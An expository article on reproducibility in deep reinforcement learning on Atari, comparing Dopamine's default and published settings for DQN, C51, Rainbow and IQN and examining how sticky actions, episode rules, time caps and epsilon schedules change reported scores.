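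The published columns are not entirely reliable. The table gives DQN's evaluation epsilon as 0.01, but the configuration file in the paper's appendix sets it to 0.05, which makes the agent act at random five times as often in test games. The table also lists IQN as ending episodes when a life is lost, but the printed file for IQN's published settings has no line that switches this rule on. A later copy of the file includes the line.

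Hessel and colleagues set Rainbow's epsilon to 0 because its noisy layers already make the agent explore. They lowered epsilon gradually to 0.01 only in versions without noisy layers, over what they describe as 250,000 frames. Dopamine's file sets this period to 250,000 agent steps, or a million frames. Either Dopamine's schedule is four times as long as the original, or one of the two sources has the wrong unit.

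Castro and colleagues wanted a "consistent" set of settings that others could use as a baseline and then vary. They say they did not look for the best settings. Google promises an "apples to apples" comparison on its page of baseline results, and warns that changing the settings can greatly affect performance "without necessarily being indicative of an algorithmic difference".

The paper calls the default settings uniform, but the configuration files show that several important values still differ between agents:

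| Default setting | DQN | C51 | Rainbow | IQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | RMSProp | Adam | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 |
| Optimiser's epsilon | 0.00001 | 0.0003125 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Update horizon | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sampling from the replay memory | Uniform | Uniform | Prioritised | Uniform |

One reasonable argument for keeping different learning rates is that DQN minimises a squared error between two numbers, whereas C51 minimises the mismatch between two probability distributions. A rate that suits one may therefore be too large or too small for the other. Giving all the agents the same rate would make the files more uniform without making the comparison fairer.

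The update horizon is harder to defend. It has the same meaning for all four agents, but the default files set it to 1 for DQN and C51 and to 3 for Rainbow and IQN. DQN, C51 and Rainbow keep the values from their own papers, while Dopamine raises IQN's published horizon from 1 to 3 to match Rainbow. According to a comment in the IQN file, the changes to IQN are meant to ensure a fair comparison. The C51 file has a similar comment, but C51's horizon stays at 1.

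In Dopamine, changing a few settings in the default C51 file turns it into Rainbow. The two algorithms' default files differ in only four values that affect learning: the horizon, the sampling method, the learning rate and the optimiser's epsilon.

### A Rainbow with three of its six parts

That is possible because Dopamine uses a simplified Rainbow. It keeps three of the published Rainbow's six additions to DQN (C51's distribution of returns, prioritised replay and multi-step learning) and leaves out double Q-learning, the dueling network and the noisy layers. Because it has no noisy layers for exploration, it uses epsilon-greedy exploration like the other agents.

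Castro and colleagues chose the three parts of Rainbow that Hessel and colleagues had found most important. Hessel and colleagues removed one part at a time from the full agent and measured how far the median score over 57 games fell. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step learning lowered the median most, and full Rainbow beat both of these reduced versions in 53 of the games. Removing the distribution of returns had the next largest effect. Removing the dueling network or double Q-learning made little difference to the median, although either could help or hurt in a particular game.

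Omitting the noisy layers is harder to justify. Removing them lowered the median and caused large drops in several games, with small gains in others. Each of these tests also removed only one of the six parts, while Dopamine removes three at once. The separate tests cannot establish the combined effect, because one part may make up for the absence of another.

"Rainbow" therefore refers to two different algorithms. When Dopamine runs Rainbow with its "published settings", it applies the values from Rainbow's paper to an agent with fewer components, so it does not repeat the published experiment. The Rainbow that SimPLe beat on Atari 100k was also this reduced version, because Dopamine had no other in 2019.

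### *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*

To see whether settings affect conclusions, Castro and colleagues trained each of the four agents with its published settings and again with the defaults. They plotted the results for two games, *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*, averaging each curve over five runs, for a total of 80 runs.

In *Space Invaders* the agents kept roughly the same order. In *Seaquest* they did not:

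| *Seaquest* | Result |
|---|---|
| Published settings | C51 leads the other three by a large margin, and Rainbow is ahead of IQN by a smaller one |
| Default settings | IQN leads all the others from early in training |

A researcher who saw only the *Seaquest* plot with published settings would have recommended C51 and ranked IQN below Rainbow, but would have recommended IQN after seeing only the plot with default settings.

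The scores also changed so much that the paired plots need different vertical scales. Castro and colleagues attribute this mostly to sticky actions, which they tested separately.

Castro and colleagues ran the default settings on 60 games but reported the published settings on only these two, which are too few to estimate how often such reversals happen. They also judged the change by eye, without a statistical test, and wrote cautiously that IQN "seems to dominate". Still, C51's large lead under the published settings makes it unlikely that luck alone explains the whole reversal.

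Dabney and colleagues list median human-normalised scores over 57 games, from runs without sticky actions, of 230% for Rainbow, 218% for IQN, 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN. C51's victory in *Seaquest* was therefore an exception to the usual order of the published agents. When IQN overtook C51 under the defaults, those two agents ranked in their usual order, so the reversal does not mean that the defaults gave the wrong answer.

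### Which setting changed the order

The obvious reading is that the published comparison was unfair and that the uniform settings revealed the better algorithm. The configuration files do not support so simple a conclusion, because the move to the defaults changed far more for some agents than for others:

| Agent | What changes between published and default settings | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
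| Rainbow | Sticky actions, end of episode | 2 |
| C51 | The same two, plus epsilon decay, minimum history and target-network period | 5 |
| DQN | The same five as C51, plus training epsilon and evaluation epsilon | 7 |
| IQN | The same five as C51, plus update horizon, learning rate and Adam's epsilon | 8 |

(The count for IQN follows the paper's table for the end of an episode. By the printed file it would be seven.)

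IQN, the agent that rose to the top, changed the most. Its update horizon is the main suspect. With a horizon of 3, the target becomes

target = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ · (estimated value three steps later)

With multi-step learning, information about a reward reaches earlier situations in fewer updates. Hessel and colleagues call the number of steps a sensitive setting. They tried 1, 3 and 5, and found that 3 was best by the end of training. Dabney and colleagues had predicted that IQN would benefit from Rainbow's other improvements, which include multi-step learning. Dopamine used multi-step learning for IQN but not for C51.

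This explanation also has some evidence against it. Rainbow has a horizon of 3 under both sets of settings, yet it was far behind C51 in *Seaquest* under the published ones, so a longer horizon was not enough to get the top score in that game. It may have helped IQN only when combined with something else, such as the new environment rules, or it may have hardly helped at all.

C51 may also have lost its lead for reasons unrelated to IQN. Five of its settings changed, including both environment rules, and its large lead might have depended on playing without sticky actions or on treating each lost life as the end of an episode. It also started learning sooner and had a quarter as long to explore before epsilon reached its final value. Any of these changes could have lowered C51's score enough for IQN to pass it with little or no improvement of its own.

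It is also unclear which learning rate and Adam epsilon produced IQN's curve in the paper. According to the appendix, the default file raises the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.0000625 and roughly halves epsilon, so that both match Rainbow's values. But Google's page of baseline results describes the learning rates and optimisers as "taken as published", and a later copy of the file has IQN's original values. The learning rates differ by only a quarter, which seems less likely to explain the reversal than tripling the horizon.

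Two further experiments would narrow this down, each needing a change to one line of a configuration file, but Castro and colleagues report neither. The first would run IQN with all the defaults except a horizon of 1. If IQN fell behind C51, its longer horizon was necessary for its lead. The second would run C51 with all the defaults except a horizon of 3. If C51 caught up with IQN, the gap between the two agents was due to their unequal horizons.

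A standard Atari run takes around five days, according to *Dopamine 2.0* (Castro and Bellemare, 2019), so the two experiments, with five runs each, would take about 50 days on one graphics processor. Separating all the causes would take much longer, because IQN's eight changes can be on or off in 256 combinations. Five runs of each combination would be 1,280 runs for one game, more than the 1,200 the team needed for its baselines for four agents in 60 games.

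So the experiment supports the claim that the settings together can change which agent wins. It does not identify the setting responsible, and it does not establish that IQN is better than C51 in *Seaquest* all else being equal, because the two agents differed in other ways under both sets of settings. One could also question whether IQN remained the same algorithm. Hessel and colleagues count multi-step learning as one of the six ideas that make up Rainbow, and on that view Dopamine's default IQN includes a piece of Rainbow. The *Seaquest* result is a ranking reversal if the multi-step horizon is merely a setting, but if the horizon is part of the algorithm, the two plots compare slightly different sets of algorithms.

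### Later versions

Google has changed Dopamine considerably since 2018, so a paper that reports "Dopamine's DQN" should also give the version. The second version, announced in February 2019, left the core unchanged but added support for other environments with a limited set of actions, including small classic problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, on which an agent trains in minutes.

In August 2020 Google added agents written in JAX, its newer library for numerical computing. The first ones included QR-DQN, a forerunner of IQN that learns a fixed set of quantiles. Full Rainbow, with all six parts, followed in June 2021. Dopamine has contained both versions of Rainbow since then, so a paper that cites only "Rainbow (Dopamine)" could mean either. In August 2021 Dopamine gained support for Atari 100k and soft actor-critic (SAC), an agent for tasks with continuous actions. In June 2024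 the front page of the *Dopamine* repository listed DQN, C51, Rainbow, IQN and SAC as its JAX agents. PPO was among them by May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

Some of Dopamine's default settings for DQN have changed since 2018. In May 2022 Google made mean squared error the default loss for the JAX version. The 2018 DQN file uses RMSProp as the optimiser, but the 2024 checklist by theovincent lists Adam, with Rainbow's learning rate, which is a quarter of the 2018 rate. Google's baseline page now lists the JAX files as the defaults, but includes a note that the figures in its settings table are for the older TensorFlow versions.

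As of 2026 the project sees little activity but has not been abandoned. Google's package page describes the JAX agents as "actively maintained" and the TensorFlow agents as "legacy", and in April 2026 it listed 4.1.2 as the latest version. OpenTrain's page on the code for the paper *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the repository's last change as 24 March 2026.

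Dopamine's development depends on very few people. Around mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms counted 346 recorded changes since the project began, 154 of them by Castro. Only six were made in the preceding year, by two people, and 110 issues were open. According to Google's notes for contributors, the team does not accept outside code "due to lack of bandwidth" and asks people to report problems or request features instead.

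## The rules of the test environment

Two of the differences between the published settings and Dopamine's defaults, sticky actions and when a training episode ends, concern the games rather than the agents. Agents trained on *Seaquest* under different rules have worked on different problems, even if both papers list the result under *Seaquest*.

Castro describes the choice of environment settings in terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), the model for which researchers usually define their algorithms. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Atari games have no official MDP definition, so experimenters create one through the settings they choose. Frame skip and frame stacking affect what counts as a state, the action set determines what the agent can do, random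 starts determine where an episode begins, and clipping changes the rewards. Sticky actions and life-loss termination change the transition probabilities.

Machado and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that by 2017 papers had come to differ in when an episode ends, how much randomness they add, how they count training data, how they choose hyperparameters and how they summarise scores. Some groups tuned their agents on a few games and tested them on the rest, others tuned on the whole collection, and a few tuned separately for each game. Researchers often compared scores despite these differences, because rerunning an older agent on 60 games takes a lot of computation.

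### Memorising a deterministic game

Because the games are deterministic and the ALE starts every episode of a game in the same state, a program can search for one good sequence of actions and replay it, without learning to respond to anything on the screen.

Machado and colleagues describe such a program, the Brute, which some of them had built to exploit this weakness:

1. It stores everything that has happened since the start of the episode as a path through a tree. The tree branches wherever the program has tried different actions.
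2. When an episode ends, it works backwards along the path and gives each action the reward that followed plus the value of the best known continuation. Untried actions count as minus infinity, so a value is always the best result found so far.
3. In the next episode it follows the best known path, with an occasional random action in case there is a better one. It experiments less at points in the tree that it has visited often.

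The Brute needs to try each branch only once, because the same action after the same history always has the same result. It never applies what it learned on one screen to a similar screen. Even so, in a 2015 test that Machado and colleagues cite, it outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

### Sticky actions

To defeat memorisation, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the ALE. On every frame, the software executes

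- the action the agent has chosen, with probability 1 − ς
- the action executed on the previous frame, with probability ς

The paper sets ς (sigma) to 0.25. The probability that a new action starts k frames late is ςᵏ(1 − ς), although the formula printed in the paper swaps ς and 1 − ς. A new action therefore starts on time in 75% of cases and one frame late in 19%, and the average delay is a third of a frame. If the agent holds each action for four frames, the chance that the software never executes it is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. The agent is not told about delays and sees only the resulting screens.

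A delay this small hardly matters to an agent that looks at the screen and corrects itself, but it makes a memorised sequence of actions unreliable. If the sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

With sticky actions, an agent also does better if it leaves a margin for error. In *Q\*bert*, a character hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping off the edge. The agent can avoid this by releasing the joystick before the character lands, since the old action will probably not last long enough to cause another hop. Machado and colleagues contrast this with a random delay, during which the agent could not switch to a different action.

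They tested the Brute and two learning agents on five games, with and without sticky actions, for 50 million frames. One learning agent was DQN. The other was Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. It had no neural network and relied on Blob-PROST, a hand-designed description of the screen as patches of colour and their relative positions. Each cell gives the score without sticky actions, then with them:

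| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions the Brute wins two of the five games by a wide margin. With them it comes last in all five.

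Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially hurt only the Brute's performance. That is fair for DQN, but Sarsa(λ) scored lower with them in every game, by almost a fifth in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders*. In *Space Invaders*, Sarsa(λ) led DQN by 50 points without sticky actions and trailed it by 104 with them. With 24 runs of Sarsa(λ) and five of DQN, those gaps are roughly two and a half and six standard errors respectively, so this looks like a real ranking reversal between two agents that do not memorise sequences.

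Castro and colleagues ran a similar test in Dopamine with DQN and Rainbow. Sticky actions usually lowered scores, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them in *Space Invaders*. Rainbow outperformed DQN with or without sticky actions, which was one of the reasons Castro and colleagues made them the default.

Sticky actions can hurt some algorithms for reasons unrelated to memorisation. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) learns partly by predicting which action it took between successive screens. With sticky actions, the game sometimes executes a different action from the one the agent chose, so some training examples have the wrong label. The agent's mean score fell slightly, which the paper attributes to this mislabelling, but it still beat the human benchmark.

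### Random starts and random frame skips

DQN's developers had tried a milder remedy, in which the agent does nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode. These steps are called no-ops. They vary the opening slightly and leave the agent in full control afterwards. But the game remains deterministic after the opening, so a program like the Brute can memorise one sequence of actions for each opening. In *Freeway*, initial no-ops have no effect.

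Another method starts each test episode from a position that a human player reached. This rewards agents that can cope with situations they would not have got into themselves. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) gives Rainbow's median human-normalised score as 231% with no-op starts and between 153% and 159% with human starts. Some of that drop may have little to do with skill. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent starting late in a game of *Pong* can no longer score the full 21 points.

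OpenAI's Gym, a widely used library of test environments, instead varied how many frames each action lasts. This comes closest to sticky actions, but the chosen action always takes effect immediately, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. Varying the number of frames also makes discounting irregular, because a step no longer corresponds to a fixed amount of game time.

### Life-loss termination

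Many Atari games give the player several lives. If a training episode ends only when the last life is lost, an agent may be slow to learn that losing a life is bad. DQN's developers therefore ended training episodes at each lost life but let test episodes run to the end of the game.

Ending the episode when a life is lost changes the learning target. Suppose that an action loses a life and earns no points, and that the agent values its position at the start of the next life at 50. With γ at 0.99, the target for that action is 49.5 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. An agent trained with life-loss termination therefore learns caution quickly, but it cannot learn that giving up a life is sometimes worthwhile, because its targets exclude all rewards after a death.

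Castro and colleagues compared the two rules in Dopamine, with five runs for each agent. Life-loss termination raised scores in some of the simpler games, and they cite earlier work in which it lowered scores in others. Their plots show DQN alongside one of its successors, either C51 or Rainbow, and they report the same overall pattern for both. The effect was smaller on DQN than on the successor, so the rule can widen or narrow the gap between two agents even when it doesn't change which one scores higher. Castro repeated the test on DQN alone in 2025, again with five seeds, and found that the rule could still make a large difference.

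An intermediate version is easy to confuse with the other two. The game carries on after a lost life, but the agent's replay memory records the death as the end of an episode. This signals to the agent that losing a life is bad, while still letting it see later parts of the game. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond The Rainbow*, using an agent that adds six newer improvements to Rainbow. After three runs with the life signal, they concluded that results with and without it are not comparable.

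Machado and colleagues recommend ending an episode only when the game ends, because they doubt that the life signal helps and think a general agent should not need to be told how many lives a game provides.

### Full and minimal action sets

The joystick and its button allow 18 actions, but many do the same thing in a given game. In *Phoenix*, for example, pushing the stick left, up-left or down-left has the same effect, and only eight actions are distinct. The ALE can give the agent all 18 actions or a minimal set for each game.

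With the full set, the agent must discover which controls matter, and it spends much of its random exploration on duplicate actions. The minimal set avoids this but gives the agent human-supplied knowledge about the game. Castro found that the choice could change DQN's scores considerably, again with five seeds per setting. Machado and colleagues recommend the full set, but Dopamine uses the minimal one because Gym provided it.

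Minimal sets can also change without the experimenter noticing. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report that the minimal set for some games differs between versions of the ALE, and that this caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce DQN's score in *Breakout*.

*Breakout* also shows how the rules interact. After losing a ball, the player must press the fire button to get another. If the episode ends at each lost life, the agent has less need to learn this. If the game continues, an agent that does not press the button can wait a long time and fill its replay memory with useless screens. Toromanoff and colleagues think a general agent should learn to press the button, but suspect that the full action set makes this harder.

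### Frame skip and frame stacking

With a frame skip of five instead of the usual four, the agent can react 12 times per second instead of 15. A longer skip makes the agent's control less precise, but the consequences of an action appear in fewer steps, which often makes learning easier.

Frame skip also changes how quickly an agent discounts future rewards in game time, even when γ stays the same. With γ at 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, which is 4.6 seconds of play with a frame skip of four and 5.7 seconds with a frame skip of five. An agent with a frame skip of five also makes a fifth fewer decisions in the same number of frames.

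The agent usually receives a stack of four merged images, which covers about a quarter of a second of play but omits half of the frames in that period.

Castro uses this to argue that the ALE is better described as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations do not show the full state, than as an MDP in which each screen is a state. In an MDP, the current state contains everything the agent needs to make the best decision. If each screen were a state, stacking earlier screens with the current one would not help, yet DQN's performance could depend heavily on the size of the stack. His results for frame skip are weaker evidence, because frame skip also changes how often the agent can act.

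A single screen does not show the full state of the game, so the DQN paper formally defines the state as the entire history of screens and actions. But the DQN agent saw only the last four images, so a theorem that assumes full knowledge of the state does not automatically apply to it.

### Reward clipping

Because clipping makes all positive rewards equal, the agent learns to collect rewards often, whatever their size.

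Toromanoff and colleagues give *Bowling* as an example. A series of strikes earns one large reward, which clipping reduces to 1. The agent gets more clipped reward by knocking down the pins a few at a time, so it learns to avoid strikes. They suspect a similar problem in *Kangaroo*, where agents collect easy points on the first level and never try to reach the next, although clipping may only make an existing lack of exploration worse.

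Some early agents put games on a common scale without clipping, by dividing every reward by the size of the first one they received. This preserves the differences between rewards within a game, but it works well only if the first reward is typical.

### The cap on episode length

Most experimenters stop an episode after a fixed time even if the game is not over. Machado and colleagues used 5 minutes (18,000 frames), while the Rainbow and IQN papers used 30 minutes. In easy games such as *Atlantis*, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is about six times as high with the 30-minute limit. Strong agents then all finish with nearly the same score, and the small differences between them have little to do with the algorithms.

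Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow and their own Rainbow-IQN, which replaces Rainbow's C51 component with IQN, without a practical time limit. They recorded the score each agent had reached after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end of the game. The percentages use a scale on which random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%:

| Cap | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
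|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 2.61% | 14.9% | 17.6% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 2.81% | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| None | 2.83% | 3.13% | 24.5% | 30.9% |

Rainbow-IQN leads under every cap. But its median with a 5-minute cap is the same as Rainbow's with a 30-minute cap, so a researcher who compared these two medians would report a tie.

"Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?" recommends removing the cap on episode length, partly because human players needed hours to set the records. Some limit is still necessary because a bug in *Battle Zone* can freeze play indefinitely, and more than 20 hours of random actions did not end the game. The paper's benchmark, SABER, therefore stops an episode after 5 minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours in total.

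*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) defends the 30-minute cap, arguing that an agent in *Kangaroo* can run in circles forever and that a good agent should reach a high score quickly. The limit on time without reward stops an agent that circles without earning anything, but not one that collects a small reward on every lap. Toromanoff and colleagues saw agents do this in several games, including *Kangaroo*.

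A more recent benchmark, *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), gives every agent the same playing time, to stop cautious models from scoring more simply by playing for longer. It tests vision-language models, which take in images and text, on 20 Atari games. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the game restarts if it ends early. The benchmark counts 30 frames per second, half the console's rate, so a run would last 15 seconds on the console. In *Demon Attack*, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores was 52% of the mean when runs lasted until the game was over, and 33% with the fixed time.

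Their evidence that caution itself raises scores is weaker. Telling the model to avoid being hit raised its average score in *Phoenix* from 178 to 195, but the standard error in a similar set of 30 runs was about 20.

### The recommended protocol and its benchmark

Machado and colleagues recommend sticky actions with ς at 0.25, all 18 actions, episodes that end only when the game does, and hyperparameters chosen on a small set of training games. They also want scores from training itself, at several points along the way. They then ran DQN and Sarsa(λ) under these rules on 60 games, with a frame skip of five and the 5-minute cap. Some of the average scores:

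| Game | Sarsa(λ), 10 million frames | DQN, 10 million frames | Sarsa(λ), 200 million frames | DQN, 200 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 1,200 | 694 | 2,234 | 5,701 |
| *Star Gunner* | 1,002 | 603 | 1,108 | 39,270 |
| *Seaquest* | 788 | 312 | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 2,627 | 1,676 | 4,441 | 3,116 |
| *Frostbite* | 1,375 | 242 | 3,207 | 280 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 117 | 0.2 | 574 | 0 |

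After 10 million frames, DQN led in fewer than a fifth of the games because it first had to learn to interpret the screen. Over the full run, the two agents won about equally often. Earlier work under other rules had found the same balance, which Machado and colleagues take as a sign that their protocol does not favour either method. Both agents scored lower than in previously published results only in *Breakout*, *Gopher* and *Pong*.

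Rainbow seems to have lost more. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained it under these recommendations, with a 30-minute cap to match the original experiment, its median fell from 4.20% to 2.61% of the world-record scale. That 1.59-point drop is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules. However, three rules changed at once, the code was new, and the original scores were inflated because they came from the best version of the agent found during training. The rules alone may account for much less than the full drop.

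### Whether a standard rule is arbitrary

Atari games don't require a stickiness of 0.25 or a limit of 5 minutes, so one could object that a standard protocol only replaces many arbitrary choices with one. Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions to leave the difficulty unchanged for agents that do not exploit determinism. The drop in Sarsa(λ)'s scores, the usual drop in Dopamine's test and the mislabelled actions in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* suggest that they achieved this only approximately.

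Some researchers also see legitimate uses for determinism. The developers of Go-Explore, an agent that achieved record scores in the very difficult *Montezuma's Revenge*, trained it without randomness and argued for separate benchmarks with and without randomness in training. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the same conditions in training and testing, which they consider closer to realistic tasks.

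The case for a standard is mainly economic. If everyone uses the same rules, a new agent can be compared with published scores and nobody has to retrain the old ones. An arbitrary rule serves this purpose as well as a natural one, provided that people adopt it, and adoption has been patchy:

| Rule | Rainbow (2017) | ALE benchmark (2017) | Dopamine (2018) | SABER (2019) | AtariBench (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
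| Sticky actions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| End of a training episode | Life lost | Game over | Game over | Game over | No training |
| Actions offered | Minimal | All 18 | Minimal | All 18 | Varies by game |
| Frame skip | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Cap on play | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 100 hours | 30 seconds |

Castro asks authors to state explicitly how their benchmark maps onto the mathematical problem, including the options they chose, the library versions and all the hyperparameters. This takes almost no effort, and because he does not propose another set of rules, researchers remain free to choose ones that suit their question. It would let a reader see that two published scores for *Seaquest* come from different problems, but someone would still have to rerun one of the agents to find out which agent is better.

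## Exploration schedules

An agent's exploration settings determine how often it tries something other than the action it currently rates highest, and therefore which parts of a game it gets to learn about. For DQN and the other agents that use epsilon-greedy exploration, there are four numbers to choose:

- The warm-up length is the number of agent steps before learning starts. Epsilon is 1 during this period, so the agent plays entirely at random.
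- The decay length is the number of steps that epsilon then takes to fall to its final value.
- The final epsilon applies for the rest of training.
- The evaluation epsilon applies in test games, with learning switched off.

Epsilon usually falls in a straight line. If n is the decay length and t is the number of steps since the decay began, then

epsilon = start + min(1, t/n) × (final − start)

Halfway through the decay in Dopamine's default settings, epsilon is 1 + 0.5 × (0.01 − 1) = 0.505. Researchers still use this schedule outside games. For example, *Learning and interpreting policies for simultaneous entanglement requests in quantum networks* (2026) gives the same formula.

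### Counting the random actions

Over a full run of 50 million agent steps, the expected number of random actions is the sum of epsilon over all the steps. During the decay, the average epsilon is halfway between 1 and the final value. The table compares Dopamine's defaults with two sets of published DQN settings, assuming that the decay starts after the warm-up (libraries differ on this, but it changes each total by less than 50,000):

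| | Dopamine defaults | DQN, 2017 settings | DQN, 2015 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 20,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Decay | 250,000 × 0.505 = 126,250 | 1,000,000 × 0.505 = 505,000 | 1,000,000 × 0.55 = 550,000 |
| Rest of training | 49,730,000 × 0.01 = 497,300 | 48,950,000 × 0.01 = 489,500 | 48,950,000 × 0.1 = 4,895,000 |
| Total | about 0.64 million | about 1.04 million | about 5.5 million |

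The middle column is included because the C51 paper reran DQN in 2017 with a lower final epsilon. Castro and colleagues supply a configuration file for each version, so "DQN with its published settings" can mean either one. The original takes five times as many random actions as the rerun.

The final epsilon affects the total number of random actions far more than the decay length does. The second column has four times the decay length of the first and 0.4 million more random actions. The third differs from the second only in its higher final epsilon, and it has 4.5 million more. The decay length mainly affects the first million steps or so.

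Taking more random actions does not necessarily improve exploration. Suppose that reaching a new part of a game takes 50 correct decisions in a row, a little over three seconds of play, and that the agent has already learned them. With epsilon at 0.1, the chance of making all 50 without a random action is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With epsilon at 0.01, it is about 60%. A high final epsilon therefore hurts an agent that must play precisely to see anything new, although it helps one that has settled on a poor habit near the start of a game.

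(A random choice sometimes lands on the action the agent would have taken anyway. With m actions available, the chance of actually departing from the preferred one is epsilon × (1 − 1/m). At an epsilon of 0.1 this is 8.3% with six actions and 9.4% with all 18, so the choice of action set slightly changes the amount of exploration too.)

### Why a schedule does not carry over to a shorter run

Dopamine decays epsilon over 250,000 steps, which is only 0.5% of a 50-million-step run but longer than an entire Atari 100k run. After 100,000 steps, 80,000 of the decay steps have passed, and epsilon is still 1 − 0.99 × 0.32, or about 0.68.

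Agents built for Atari 100k have much shorter schedules. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro (2024), in *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*, list a decay of 2,000 steps for Data-Efficient Rainbow and 5,000 for DrQ(ε), both with a warm-up of 1,600. Applied to 100,000 steps, the schedules compare as follows:

| Schedule | Epsilon at the end | Random actions |
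|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 settings | 0.96 | 98,900 |
| Dopamine defaults | 0.68 | 87,300 |
| DrQ(ε) | 0.01 | 5,100 |
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 0.01 | 3,600 |

With Dopamine's defaults, 87% of the agent's actions would be random. This may have contributed to Rainbow's poor results against SimPLe. Kaiser and colleagues tuned three of Rainbow's settings for that comparison, but not the decay length. If they left it at Dopamine's default, their Rainbow was still choosing most of its actions at random when training ended.

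One remedy is to set the decay length as a share of total training. The agents in *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lower epsilon from 1 to 0.01 over the first 10% of 30 million steps. *NFQ2.0* (2025), which revisits an older relative of DQN on a cart-pole balancing task, lowers it from 0.8 to 0.05 over the first quarter of the training episodes. Data-Efficient Rainbow's decay is much shorter than DQN's in steps, but both take up 2% of training (2,000 of 100,000 steps and 1 million of 50 million).

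However, there is no agreed share of training over which epsilon should decay. If it decays over the first 10%, an agent due to train for 30 million steps still has an epsilon of 0.67 after 1 million steps, while an identical agent due to train for 10 million has already reached 0.01. Their scores at that point are not comparable, although both have had the same amount of experience.

### Evaluation epsilon

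The evaluation epsilon does not affect what the agent learns, but it can change the reported score. The 2015 DQN evaluation used 0.05, which produces a random action every 1.3 seconds on average, or 1,350 in a 30-minute game. Dopamine uses 0.001, which produces one every 67 seconds on average, or 27 per game.

If one random action in 50 costs the agent a life, random actions alone would kill it about once every 67 seconds at an epsilon of 0.05. At 0.001, they would kill it about once every 56 minutes, which is longer than most test games last. An agent that steers close to danger would lose more from the higher value than one that keeps its distance, so the evaluation epsilon could in principle change which of two trained agents scores higher.

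Random actions can also raise a score. In *Breakout*, an agent that has never learned to press the fire button must wait for a random press to get its next ball. With four available actions, the wait averages about five seconds at an epsilon of 0.05 and more than four minutes at 0.001.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* notes that some randomness in tests adds variety to games that would otherwise be nearly identical, since the console is deterministic. Sticky actions now provide that variety, so experimenters have less reason to use a high evaluation epsilon.

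The same paper has some of the best evidence that exploration settings affect scores, although it does not separate them from other changes. Double DQN, which adds double Q-learning to DQN, first ran with DQN's own settings and then in a tuned version. For the tuned version, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver lowered the final epsilon from 0.1 to 0.01 and the evaluation epsilon to 0.001, refreshed the target network less often, and made a small change to the network's last layer. Human-normalised scores over 49 games, with test games starting from positions that a human player had reached:

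| Agent | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 47.5% | 122.0% |
| Double DQN with DQN's settings | 88.4% | 273.1% |
| Double DQN after tuning | 116.7% | 475.2% |

The new algorithm added 41 points to the median, and tuning added another 28. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would credit double Q-learning with all 69. The paper reports that each tuning change helped, except in *Tennis*, where the lower epsilon during training seemed to hurt. It gives no separate figures for the changes.

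A similar case on Atari 100k is DrQ, a version of DQN that also trains on slightly altered copies of its screen images. Its original code used a final epsilon of 0.1 and an evaluation epsilon of 0.05. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) considered these values non-standard and also ran the agent with 0.01 and 0.001 respectively, calling this version DrQ(ε). They ran each version 100 times on each of 26 games. They cite the Dopamine paper, whose defaults had become a norm within three years, for the "standard" values. Both epsilons changed together, so the comparison cannot separate any effect of better learning from that of steadier play during evaluation.

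The choice between training scores and test scores matters less when the final training epsilon is low. Castro and colleagues compared scores from training, at an epsilon of 0.01, with scores from test games, at 0.001, and found little difference over five runs. They concluded that Dopamine's users can rely on training scores and skip the test games. That conclusion does not extend to agents that train at an epsilon of 0.1.

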